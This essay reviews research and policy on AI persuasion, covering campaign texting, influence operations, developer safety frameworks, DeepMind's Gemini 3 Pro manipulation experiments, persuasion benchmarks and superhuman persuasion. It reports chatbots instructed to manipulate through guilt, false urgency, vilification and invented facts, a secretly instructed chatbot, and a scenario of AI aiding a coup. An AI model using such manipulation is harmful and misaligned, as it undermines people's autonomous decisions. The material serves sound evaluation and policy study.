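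We would also need to know how many people reply to similar texts from human volunteers, since political texting has problems that have little to do with AI. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and finds them "super, super annoying". Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports only a small effect on turnout, which is probably easier to change than a voter's choice of candidate.

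Some campaigns also had aims other than persuasion. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that his campaign used AI texting to help people feel "seen and listened to". The systems also record what voters care about, which a campaign can use even if nobody changes their mind.

### AI-made advertisements and influence operations

AI-made advertisements reached many more people than the text conversations did, but they are a poor test of the AI persuasion that researchers have studied. Tadepalli cites an estimate that midterm campaigns spent at least $187 million on them, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and says the campaigns acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. An advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections. It may also combine AI-generated pictures with a human-written script, in which case its success or failure would be weak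 evidence of how well AI argues.

In 2024, OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations that used its models. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in it scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Their reach was limited even though people who run covert operations have fewer scruples than election campaigners and so might be expected to get more out of AI. Several operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

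A low Breakout score, like a low reply rate, is evidence of poor reach, but it doesn't measure whether the few real people who saw the posts found them convincing. The five operations are also a biased sample, because it includes only operations that OpenAI caught. A more careful operation might have reached more people and escaped notice. The five operations used models available by early 2024, so they are weak evidence about what an operation could do with the models of late 2026.

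Tadepalli adds a more recent example. The Midas Project, a watchdog, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that anyone changed their mind because of a post from an unknown account. He may be right, but this is his impression, and readers influenced by a series of such posts might not remember where the idea came from.

### What can missing evidence show?

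Tadepalli reasons that if AI persuasion were as powerful in the real world as in studies, its effects should be visible in the midterm results. Republicans did most of the spending on AI-made advertisements, so they should have gained late support that polls partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

An absence of evidence is informative only if the effect would have shown up had it existed. In the example of the text campaign, 170 people out of 100,000 changed their minds, which is 0.17% of the voters targeted. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. For the margin of error on the change between two polls to be as small as 0.17 points, each poll would need roughly this many people:

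n = 2 × 0.5² × (1.96 ÷ 0.0017)² ≈ 665,000

No pollster interviews that many people. The polls Tadepalli cites were also off by more than ten times the effect in the example, even if all 170 people switched from one party to the other, which would count each of them twice in the gap between the parties. Some other cause evidently moved the results by several points and could have hidden a small AI effect in either direction.

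The direction of the swing is also weak evidence of whether the advertisements worked. Many things affect a midterm election, such as the economy and the president's popularity, and there was no comparable group of Republicans without AI-made advertisements. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls taken after an advertisement aired would already include its effect, so only advertisements aired after the last polls could have caused a swing that the polls missed. It would be just as wrong to credit AI with Taylor's victory in Wisconsin, where a chatbot supported Taylor but the race was lopsided.

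Reply rates support Tadepalli's conclusion better than the swing does. If about 1% of the voters targeted reply, the conversations can change the minds of at most about 1% of them, however persuasive the AI is. That limit doesn't depend on polls or on what else happened in the election, but it leaves out any effect of the first text on people who read it and never replied.

The campaigns may not have used AI under the conditions in which it persuades best. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of the texting company Convos, told NPR that its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question because the era of the long political text is over. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed. The Convos bots reply within 30 seconds, but a text message has little room for facts. In Wisconsin, the bot could also draw only on material from Defend Our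 Courts.

Relatively few campaigns seem to have tried AI texting. By July 2026, Convos had reached about half of its target of 100 campaigns for the year. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which does texting and fundraising for progressives, told NPR that the risks outweighed the benefits, because people can lead a chatbot to say "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice. Linch suspects that neither experiments nor current uses get the most out of the latest models. The effects found in studies may therefore be missing from elections partly because campaigns did not try AI texting, or did not use the methods that work best in studies.

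This is also a problem for the larger lesson about AI's progress on vaguer tasks that Tadepalli draws from the gap between studies and elections. If AI argues well but voters ignore texts from everyone, the gap reflects the limits of texting more than the limits of AI. Tadepalli could reasonably reply that a good canvasser's skill includes getting people to respond, but a fair test of that skill would compare how often people reply to human texters and to AI, and the midterm figures don't include that comparison.

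A large campaign could learn much more by not contacting a random half of its list. American states keep records of who voted, so a group the size of Defend Our Courts, with 550,000 people in each half, could measure the effect of its texts on turnout to within about 0.2 percentage points. The effect on which candidate people chose would be harder to measure, because the ballot is secret and the campaign would have to rely on a survey of both halves.

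### What if voters start the conversation?

All of these limits apply to campaigns that have to seek out voters. A growing number of voters now go to a chatbot with their own questions, which removes most of the problem of getting their attention. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) reports polling in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Another 62% said they would use Google search, which now puts an AI-written summary above its results. One voter in Baltimore said AI had cut the time he spent researching his ballot from about 20 hours to one.

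NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week. The estimate comes from a study commissioned by Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. It is more than twenty times the number of conversations Vector Political had held by July, though Vector Political is only one firm. Even if every question came from a different person, only about one in 400 American adults would be asking chatbots about politics each week.

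Campaigns have started trying to influence what chatbots say about candidates. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him and left out his focus on small businesses. He published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, and the chatbots' answers later connected his personal history to his policies. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that helps liberal candidates, says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them.

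Lloyd's experience shows that a candidate can change a chatbot's answer, but not that the new answer wins votes. Someone who looks up a candidate for the state legislature probably knows little about them, and in the experiments opinions moved most on less familiar choices. But rival candidates can publish pages too, and a chatbot that presents both fairly might cancel much of the advantage. Trust in AI is also limited, since about a third of voters in Higher Ground Labs' polling trusted information from candidates more than from AI, and another third trusted neither.

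A chatbot may also persuade people who have not asked for an argument. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations based on posts from four Reddit forums, including ones on politics and mental health. In the main condition, they did not instruct the AI to persuade. They used another AI to look for 40 persuasive techniques in its replies and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657. Only 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts contained one.

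Those numbers depend heavily on what counts as a persuasive technique. The most common was "logical appeal", found in 68.9% of the AI replies, so by this measure a chatbot is persuading whenever it gives a reason for its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. The researchers count this as social proof, though it could equally be an attempt at comfort. The study is good evidence that chatbots routinely give reasons and frame issues without being told to, but its users were simulated, so it can't show how much this influences people.

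In the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot with secret instructions to argue about a basic income raised support for its side by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

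Yet 1 percentage point is about six times the effect of the text campaign in the earlier example. It already accounts for how rarely the subject came up, because it is an average over everyone who received the chatbot, including the many who never mentioned the subject. If the effect held for 50 million users, 500,000 people would change sides. It might be smaller on a subject people know better, and users or journalists might notice if a popular chatbot kept arguing for one side.

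A chatbot's developer can give it secret instructions of this kind, and so can a government with power over the developer, but a candidate with a website can't. Nyhan and colleagues expect state control over AI development to be one of the main ways AI affects politics, because a government could build its preferred narratives into systems that people already use.

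## Which measure do AI companies and regulators use when they call persuasion dangerous?

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework covered persuasion from 2023 to 2025, Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, and European law has its own rules. These documents differ on both what to measure and where to set the limit. An AI could count as dangerous because it changes many people's minds or uses underhand methods, or because people come to harm.

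### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" in the wide sense, which includes manipulation. It counts both exploiting people's biases and misrepresenting the facts as manipulation. A salesman who explains a fund's low fees is persuading rationally. If he falsely says the offer closes tonight, he is manipulating, even if he sells the same fund to the same customer.

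The researchers argue that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it interferes with people's ability to decide for themselves. It may also have a harmful outcome, such as a customer losing money. They use a different measure for each:

- Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques.
- Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it.

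Researchers can estimate propensity from transcripts alone, but they need human participants to measure efficacy. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute explains that an automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but their effect depends on the reader, what they already thought and how long the conversation lasts.

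### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

Under its first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI tested its models and rated their risk in several categories, including persuasion. A model about as persuasive as typical human writing was a medium risk. A high-risk model would be as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country, and a critical-risk model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

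OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium level by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's evidence included its test on old Reddit threads, in which outside raters graded single replies. The test was reasonable for comparing AI with typical human writing, but it could not show whether a model could change a country's politics or talk someone into acting against their interests.

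That month, OpenAI dropped the category. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm that would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not say which ones it fails. The definition of severe harm is a more likely reason than measurability, since experiments have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. A foreign government could use AI to swing an election without killing anyone or causing damage that can be measured in money. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive OpenAI's models are.

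OpenAI also says many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It planned to deal with persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a "higher-level societal and regulatory issue".

The need for a wider response is a weak reason to stop testing, because a developer can test a model before anyone else has access to it. The new framework also leaves persuasion off its list of "Research Categories", which is for dangers that fall short of the criteria but deserve more work. In OpenAI's defence, the influence of a propaganda campaign depends heavily on its reach, which no test before release can measure.

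### What European law forbids and what it asks companies to assess

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both bans apply only if the AI causes "significant harm" or is likely to. The first ban probably doesn't cover an AI that uses only true statements to talk an ordinary investor into a ruinous purchase, because it uses no forbidden technique. It probably also doesn't cover an AI that lies to get someone to switch shampoos, because the harm is too small.

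The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet other duties under the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on the Code, describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". That wording is broader than Article 5 because it lists persuasion itself as a means. The targets can be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so a model could be dangerous even if it persuaded only a few people.

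Manipulation has returned to OpenAI's documents, partly because of the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation as a risk and gives election interference as an example. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses would meet. The document sets three levels of danger for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. Without such levels, the assessment of manipulation depends on how well OpenAI watches for misuse.

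Anthropic's position has changed in a similar way. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticised the company's Responsible Scaling Policy for not addressing manipulation. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers it. Anthropic describes the compliance framework as a way to meet legal requirements and the Responsible Scaling Policy as its own view of best practice. Anthropic therefore seems to have added manipulation to its commitments mainly because of regulation.

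The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets no threshold. It reports that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, but that AI is not yet widely used for manipulation in the real world.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this is reasonably likely to add to expected harm "at severe scale".

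Google DeepMind's threshold is based on the harm added relative to a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI's 2023 levels compared models with human persuaders. A model less persuasive than a champion debater could still cross Google DeepMind's threshold because it can hold millions of conversations.

Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and does not define how large a "substantial" change is. For biological and other weapons, the framework also has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe, but it has no such level for manipulation. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the whole framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. That criticism is particularly relevant to manipulation, because outsiders have no number to check the company's verdict against.

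### Testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues give the most detailed account of how Google DeepMind tests for manipulation. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, one for each subject in each country. Participants rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements.

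Software then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups each chatted with an AI that had a hidden aim, such as getting them to support the policy. The researchers told one of these AIs to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third group did not use AI and instead turned over on-screen cards that also favoured one side.

The researchers counted a belief as stronger if a participant who was neutral or already leaned the AI's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 out of 100 had to reach 80. Participants who started on the opposite side had to cross the midpoint to count as having changed sides.

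Participants could then sign a petition, donate part of a bonus, or make a similar commitment about their money or health. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
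| Policy | Stronger belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Stronger preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Stronger preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
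| | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both AIs clearly beat the cards at changing beliefs about policy and finance and at getting signatures and investments. The differences in donations, requests for advice and supplement trials could be due to chance. On health, the AI told to manipulate beat the cards only at getting people to change sides, and the other AI did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

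The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which look larger than the differences in shares. For example, the odds ratio for stronger preferences in finance is 4.76, but just under three times as many people strengthened their preference.

Unlike an active control, the cards favored one side, so the experiment measures how much more an AI changes people than a short leaflet would. That comparison fits Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns harm beyond what people could do without generative AI, but it makes the results depend on the quality of the leaflet. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and this may partly explain why the AI did poorly on health. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject.

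Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one country may not predict the results in another. They may be right, but these comparisons pooled the groups within each country, so a higher rate of commitments in India could mean that people there were more willing to sign or spend in general, without AI having a larger effect on them. The policies also differed between countries.

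### Did more manipulation change more minds?

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform and vilifying a group of people. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the AI that wasn't.

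One AI used these techniques more than three times as often as the other, but none of the four policy outcomes clearly differed between them. Across all three subjects, the AI told to manipulate did clearly better on only three of twelve outcomes. The researchers therefore concluded that how often an AI uses manipulative techniques (propensity) does not consistently predict how well they work (efficacy), and that developers should test both.

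Manipulation may still make an AI more persuasive. Among people who started on the other side of a policy question, the share who changed sides was 3 or 4 percentage points higher after talking to the AI told to manipulate. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −2 to 10, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

People were less likely to adopt the AI's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it vilified a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But the AI chose when to use each technique, and it may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

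A simpler explanation for the overall result is that both AIs could also use ordinary arguments, such as the facts and evidence that worked well in the large British experiment. If those arguments cause most of the persuasion, threats or guilt may add little.

The propensity measure also has weaknesses. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on harder ones. The list of eight techniques also has no general category for false statements. An AI that invented a reassuring statistic could therefore get a perfect score, even though the researchers define misrepresenting information as manipulation. This gap is serious because inaccurate claims were common in the most persuasive conversations of the British experiment.

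### How did Google DeepMind use the test?

Google DeepMind decided in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold, months before it published the larger study. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 610 people in Britain, which used the same kind of cards and measured beliefs, petitions and donations.

The company relied mainly on efficacy because its threshold concerns misuse. That is sensible, since someone who wants to misuse a model can tell it to manipulate people. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat the cards, with no significant difference between the two models. The results were not close to the level at which the company would have investigated further.

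Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. A company that had set its threshold on this propensity might have held the model back for more work. Google DeepMind said it would keep monitoring the behaviour.

The verdict was probably correct, because getting a few more people to sign a petition than a set of cards does is far from causing severe harm. But the experiment was fairly imprecise. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the margin of error on the difference in signing rates between the two would have been about 7 percentage points. The published results also left out finance, the subject on which the larger study later found the biggest effects. The report does not specify how large an effect would imply severe harm, which would also depend on how many people a malicious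 user could reach.

The report calls its measure "manipulative efficacy". Akbulut and colleagues prefer the more accurate name "persuasive efficacy" for the same kind of measure, because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments, bad ones or both. Isolating the effect of manipulation requires comparing the AI told to manipulate with the AI told not to deceive, and that comparison showed no clear difference on policy.

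### Can one model be both safe and dangerous?

Suppose a company tests two chatbots. The first is accurate, uses fair methods, and persuades far more people than a set of cards does. The second regularly uses guilt and false urgency but persuades no more people than the cards. Neither has caused significant harm so far.

| Test | Honest and persuasive | Manipulative and ineffective |
| --- | --- | --- |
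| OpenAI's 2023 levels | Could be high risk | Probably low or medium risk |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Not tested for persuasion | Not tested for persuasion |
| Efficacy compared with cards | A cause for concern | No cause for concern |
| Rate of manipulative techniques | No cause for concern | A cause for concern |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Probably legal | Probably legal unless significant harm is likely |

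Google DeepMind's threshold is hard to apply to the honest chatbot. Its wording requires "manipulative capabilities", which the company has not shown the chatbot to have. But the company's main test counts people who changed their beliefs or behaviour, whatever the cause, so the chatbot would score highly.

Part of this disagreement is about what "harmful manipulation" means. Two regulators could agree on all the facts about the honest chatbot and disagree only about whether the term includes persuading a very large number of people with true statements.

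The two regulators might still disagree about whether the company should release it, which is a policy question. One might think adults are entitled to hear accurate arguments, however persuasive. The other might worry about a single company being able to shift the opinions of millions of voters, even honestly. More experiments could show how many voters would be affected, but not how much influence one company should have.

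Each test also has a drawback. A limit on manipulative techniques would apply to the second chatbot but leave the first free to influence an election. A strict limit on efficacy would apply to the first, but it could also apply to an AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories.

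## Is there one persuasive ability behind all the measures, and could it exceed the human range?

Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 3 Pro was not dangerously manipulative mainly by testing its effect on policy opinions, petitions and donations. A company that relies on such a test assumes that the results are also evidence of how well the model could commit fraud or talk an official into a bad decision. That is reasonable if one persuasive ability underlies all these tasks. If they depend on several unrelated abilities, a model could do badly on the company's test and still be very good at fraud.

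### What would show that two tests measure the same thing?

Researchers can't observe persuasive ability directly, so they have to infer it from test scores, as they do with intelligence. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the concept it is meant to measure. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed checking whether different tests of one trait agree with one another, and whether they agree less with tests of other traits.

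The comparison with other traits matters because a score also depends on the method of testing. In research from 1920, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, probably because a rater's general impression of a teacher affected both. Tests of AI can have the same problem. If an AI judge gives higher scores to long answers, a model that writes them will do well on every test that uses that judge.

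Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of an ordinary mental-ability test that used a similar task. The scores gave no sign of a separate social skill. A persuasion test could fail in the same way if it mostly measures a model's general capability.

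### Two kinds of agreement

Measures of persuasion can agree that AI beats people and still disagree about which AI is best. These scores are made up:

| | Opinion shift | Donations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human persuaders | 5 | 5 |
| Model A | 10 | 12 |
| Model B | 11 | 11 |
| Model C | 12 | 10 |

Both measures put every model ahead of the humans, but they rank the models in opposite orders.

Real results partly fit this pattern. AI beat professional canvassers at both changing opinions and raising donations. Yet Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that the strategy that most changed opinions collected the fewest signatures.

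A lead over people on both measures doesn't prove that one ability is responsible, because AI could be ahead for a different reason each time. It might know more facts than a debater and be more patient than a fundraiser. Disagreement about strategies is also weak evidence against a single ability, since one skilled persuader may use facts to change minds and encouragement to get signatures.

Rankings of models are a more direct test. If one ability mattered most, the model that did best on one task would usually rank near the top on the others.

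### Do persuasion tests rank models in the same order?

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models. The tests are automated, and in seven of them the persuadee is another AI. The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

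Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one test and 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th on another, ρ is 0.8. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The average correlation between the eight tests that gave consistent results was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Noise explains little of the low correlation, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. The choice of models matters more, and the average's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.50.

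Part of the disagreement comes from general capability, which the researchers measured with one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. It helped with some tasks and not with others:

| The model's task | Correlation with general capability |
| --- | --- |
| Persuade an AI to accept a debatable opinion | 0.90 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Trick an AI into saying a codeword | 0.58 |
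| Con an AI into donating money | −0.04 |
| Convince an AI of a false fact | −0.57 |

The rankings from the opinion and meat tests agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but this fell to −0.01 once the researchers removed the part of each ranking that general capability predicts. This looks a lot like the failure of the social intelligence test, and it is evidence against a separate talent for persuasion that both persuasion tests detect. The tests can still be useful, because knowledge and clear reasoning probably do help a persuader.

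Scores also depend on whether a model is willing to persuade. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game that involved tricking an AI into saying a codeword, so its last place isn't evidence of low skill. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when researchers told it to argue for a false fact, it corrected the fact in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as told, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model, though it may have chosen the easier claims to defend. A low score can therefore reflect good safeguards, much as how often a model tries to manipulate can differ from how well it succeeds. Excluding direct refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation to 0.34, which is still low.

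The five tests of mostly open argument agreed with one another at 0.56 on average. The three tests of manipulation showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the rest (0.06). Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this split as tentative because they tried 18 ways of grouping the tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number tried.

Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00. Five models are too few to show that the rankings are unrelated, but regulators care most about these models. They currently have little reason to expect that whichever of the five does best on one test will also do best on another.

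*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.055 between the rankings of six models on five tasks. Some of the scores did not measure influence over anyone, which weakens the result as evidence about persuasive ability. One was the share of tokens a model kept back from a common pool, and another was how far a model's private rating favoured a particular candidate before the committee's discussion. The result still suggests that a model that manipulates in one setting won't necessarily do so in another.

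Safety tests in general often agree only weakly with one another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 53 models 56 tests of capability and safety, and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. A shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. One popular test of social bias agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one example from it, the model is told only that Maria and John go to the gym, and must say who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be sexist, or it may have missed that the question can't be answered from that information.

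The evidence so far fits a mixture of general capability, willingness and task-specific skills better than a single persuasive ability. But most of these tests involve persuading a machine. A better study would have the same ten or more models try to change real people's opinions, raise money from them and keep them persuaded for months, and then compare how the models rank on each task.

### How persuasive is AI if persuasion means everything?

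Linch, whose essays on AI persuasion the research organisation Forethought publishes, doesn't assume a single ability. In October 2026 Linch described persuasion as "a loose family of abilities" for getting people to do what you want by changing their beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity. The family includes building relationships, influencing whole populations, deceiving people and even inventing religions. Linch places AI on a rough scale with four tiers:

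| Tier | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Median human | An ordinary person |
| Median professional | A typical salesperson making sales, or a diplomat negotiating |
| Peak human | Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, or Donald Trump on television |
| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than the peak in several important ways |

On this broad reading, Linch's best guess is that current AI is more persuasive than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional. Experiments alone would suggest a higher ranking. Linch gives them less weight because they use narrow tasks in contrived settings, and because AI persuasion seems to have had much less real-world reach and impact than professional-level skill would produce.

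A later essay by Linch (2026), *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, estimates that in experiments AI is somewhere between professionals and the best humans at persuasion, while in the real world it is between the median human and professionals. Linch argues that if AI were as good as professionals at much of their work, businesses that depend on persuasion should have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers have. Linch sees only the level of use that is normal for office jobs.

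Adoption is useful evidence of AI's persuasive skill because businesses have money at stake, but it depends on more than skill. A company may avoid an AI salesperson because it fears a lawsuit, or because customers buy less when they know they are talking to a machine. It is also unclear how much impact to expect from a professional level of skill. Typical salespeople and canvassers rarely change national opinion noticeably, so the absence of a noticeable change is weak evidence that AI is less persuasive than they are.

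### Is the broad definition too broad?

One could object that nobody can test a definition that covers both selling loans and founding a religion. Even if researchers agreed about AI's level at every skill, the overall result would depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose the median human scores 1, the median professional 2 and the peak human 3, and that AI scores as follows:

| Skill | AI's score |
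| --- | --- |
| Short text conversations | 2.8 |
| Writing advertisements | 2 |
| Long relationships | 1 |
| Leading a movement | 0.5 |

If all four skills count equally, AI averages 1.6, which is below the median professional. If text conversations count for 60% and the other skills share the rest equally, it averages 2.1, which is above the median. Two people who agree on what AI can do could therefore disagree about whether it has reached the professional tier if they weight the skills differently.

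One objection to a narrow definition is that it leaves out much of what people fear. Linch worries about an AI that helps a coup succeed by convincing each general that the others already support it. That requires changing what people expect of one another, which a 14-minute chat about British policy doesn't test. A company could therefore pass every test of attitude shift and still learn very little about this danger.

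Both sides have a point, and a broad concept can still be precise. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that need not go together. The score works because doctors have agreed on the signs and how to count them. Nobody has done that for persuasion, so it would be better to report AI's level at each skill separately than to place it in one tier. Some skills, such as leading a movement, might have no good test for years, and the report should leave those blank.

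### Could AI go beyond the best human persuaders?

AI has already exceeded the human range on one narrow measure. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each layperson and debater in their first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was above AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. This lead came largely from speed and length, since AI only tied with the coached debaters at human speed. It is harder to say whether AI could surpass the best politicians and salespeople at their own work.

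People who argue about "superpersuasion" often have different things in mind. Some sceptics imagine an AI that can talk anyone into anything, which seems close to magic. Some believers also count blackmail and bribery, which makes the idea much easier to accept. Linch excludes crude threats and payments, and says superhuman persuasion wouldn't require anything like hypnosis. An AI clearly better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy would qualify.

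One reason to expect such an AI is that different people respond to different persuaders. If each of three great persuaders could win over 40% of an audience, and their successes were independent, at least one of them would succeed with:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

An AI that could imitate all three and pick the right one for each listener would nearly double their success without any new technique. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because the three would win over many of the same people, and there would be no gain if their successes overlapped completely. The AI would also have to know which approach to choose. Personalisation has added very little in experiments so far, although most of those experiments gave the AI only a few facts about a person and no chance to get to know them over time.

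AI may also have better ways to persuade than text. With voice and video, it could adjust its tone, show a friendly face and watch the listener's reactions. Video has only a small advantage over text in political messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which skilled listening on video calls did not increase persuasion. This research gives little support to the idea, but it did not test an AI that reads faces as it talks. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) suggest that humanlike AI systems may also become more persuasive by forming ongoing relationships with users. Most experiments on AI persuasion are too short to test this.

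Another argument for a high ceiling comes from historical leaders. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend's objection that society adapts to anyone who tries to gain power, whereas software stays open to an attack until someone fixes it. It replies that if powerful people in history could gain power despite this, a superintelligent AI could too, perhaps by backing several human leaders. But we remember the leaders who succeeded. Many others may have been just as persuasive and failed because the moment was wrong. If so, an AI with the same skill would usually fail too.

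### Why might there be a ceiling?

Hackenburg and colleagues say that people's fairly stable beliefs and limited attention have long made it hard to change opinions durably on a large scale, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. So far there is little sign of this, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

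Some sceptics add that evolution has already pushed humans close to the limit of persuasive ability. Unlike algebra, persuading others and doubting some of what they said mattered to our ancestors' survival and reproduction. We might therefore expect AI to overtake us in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. That order is plausible, but it doesn't show where the limit is, and evolution never produced a persuader who could read a whole library in a few hours.

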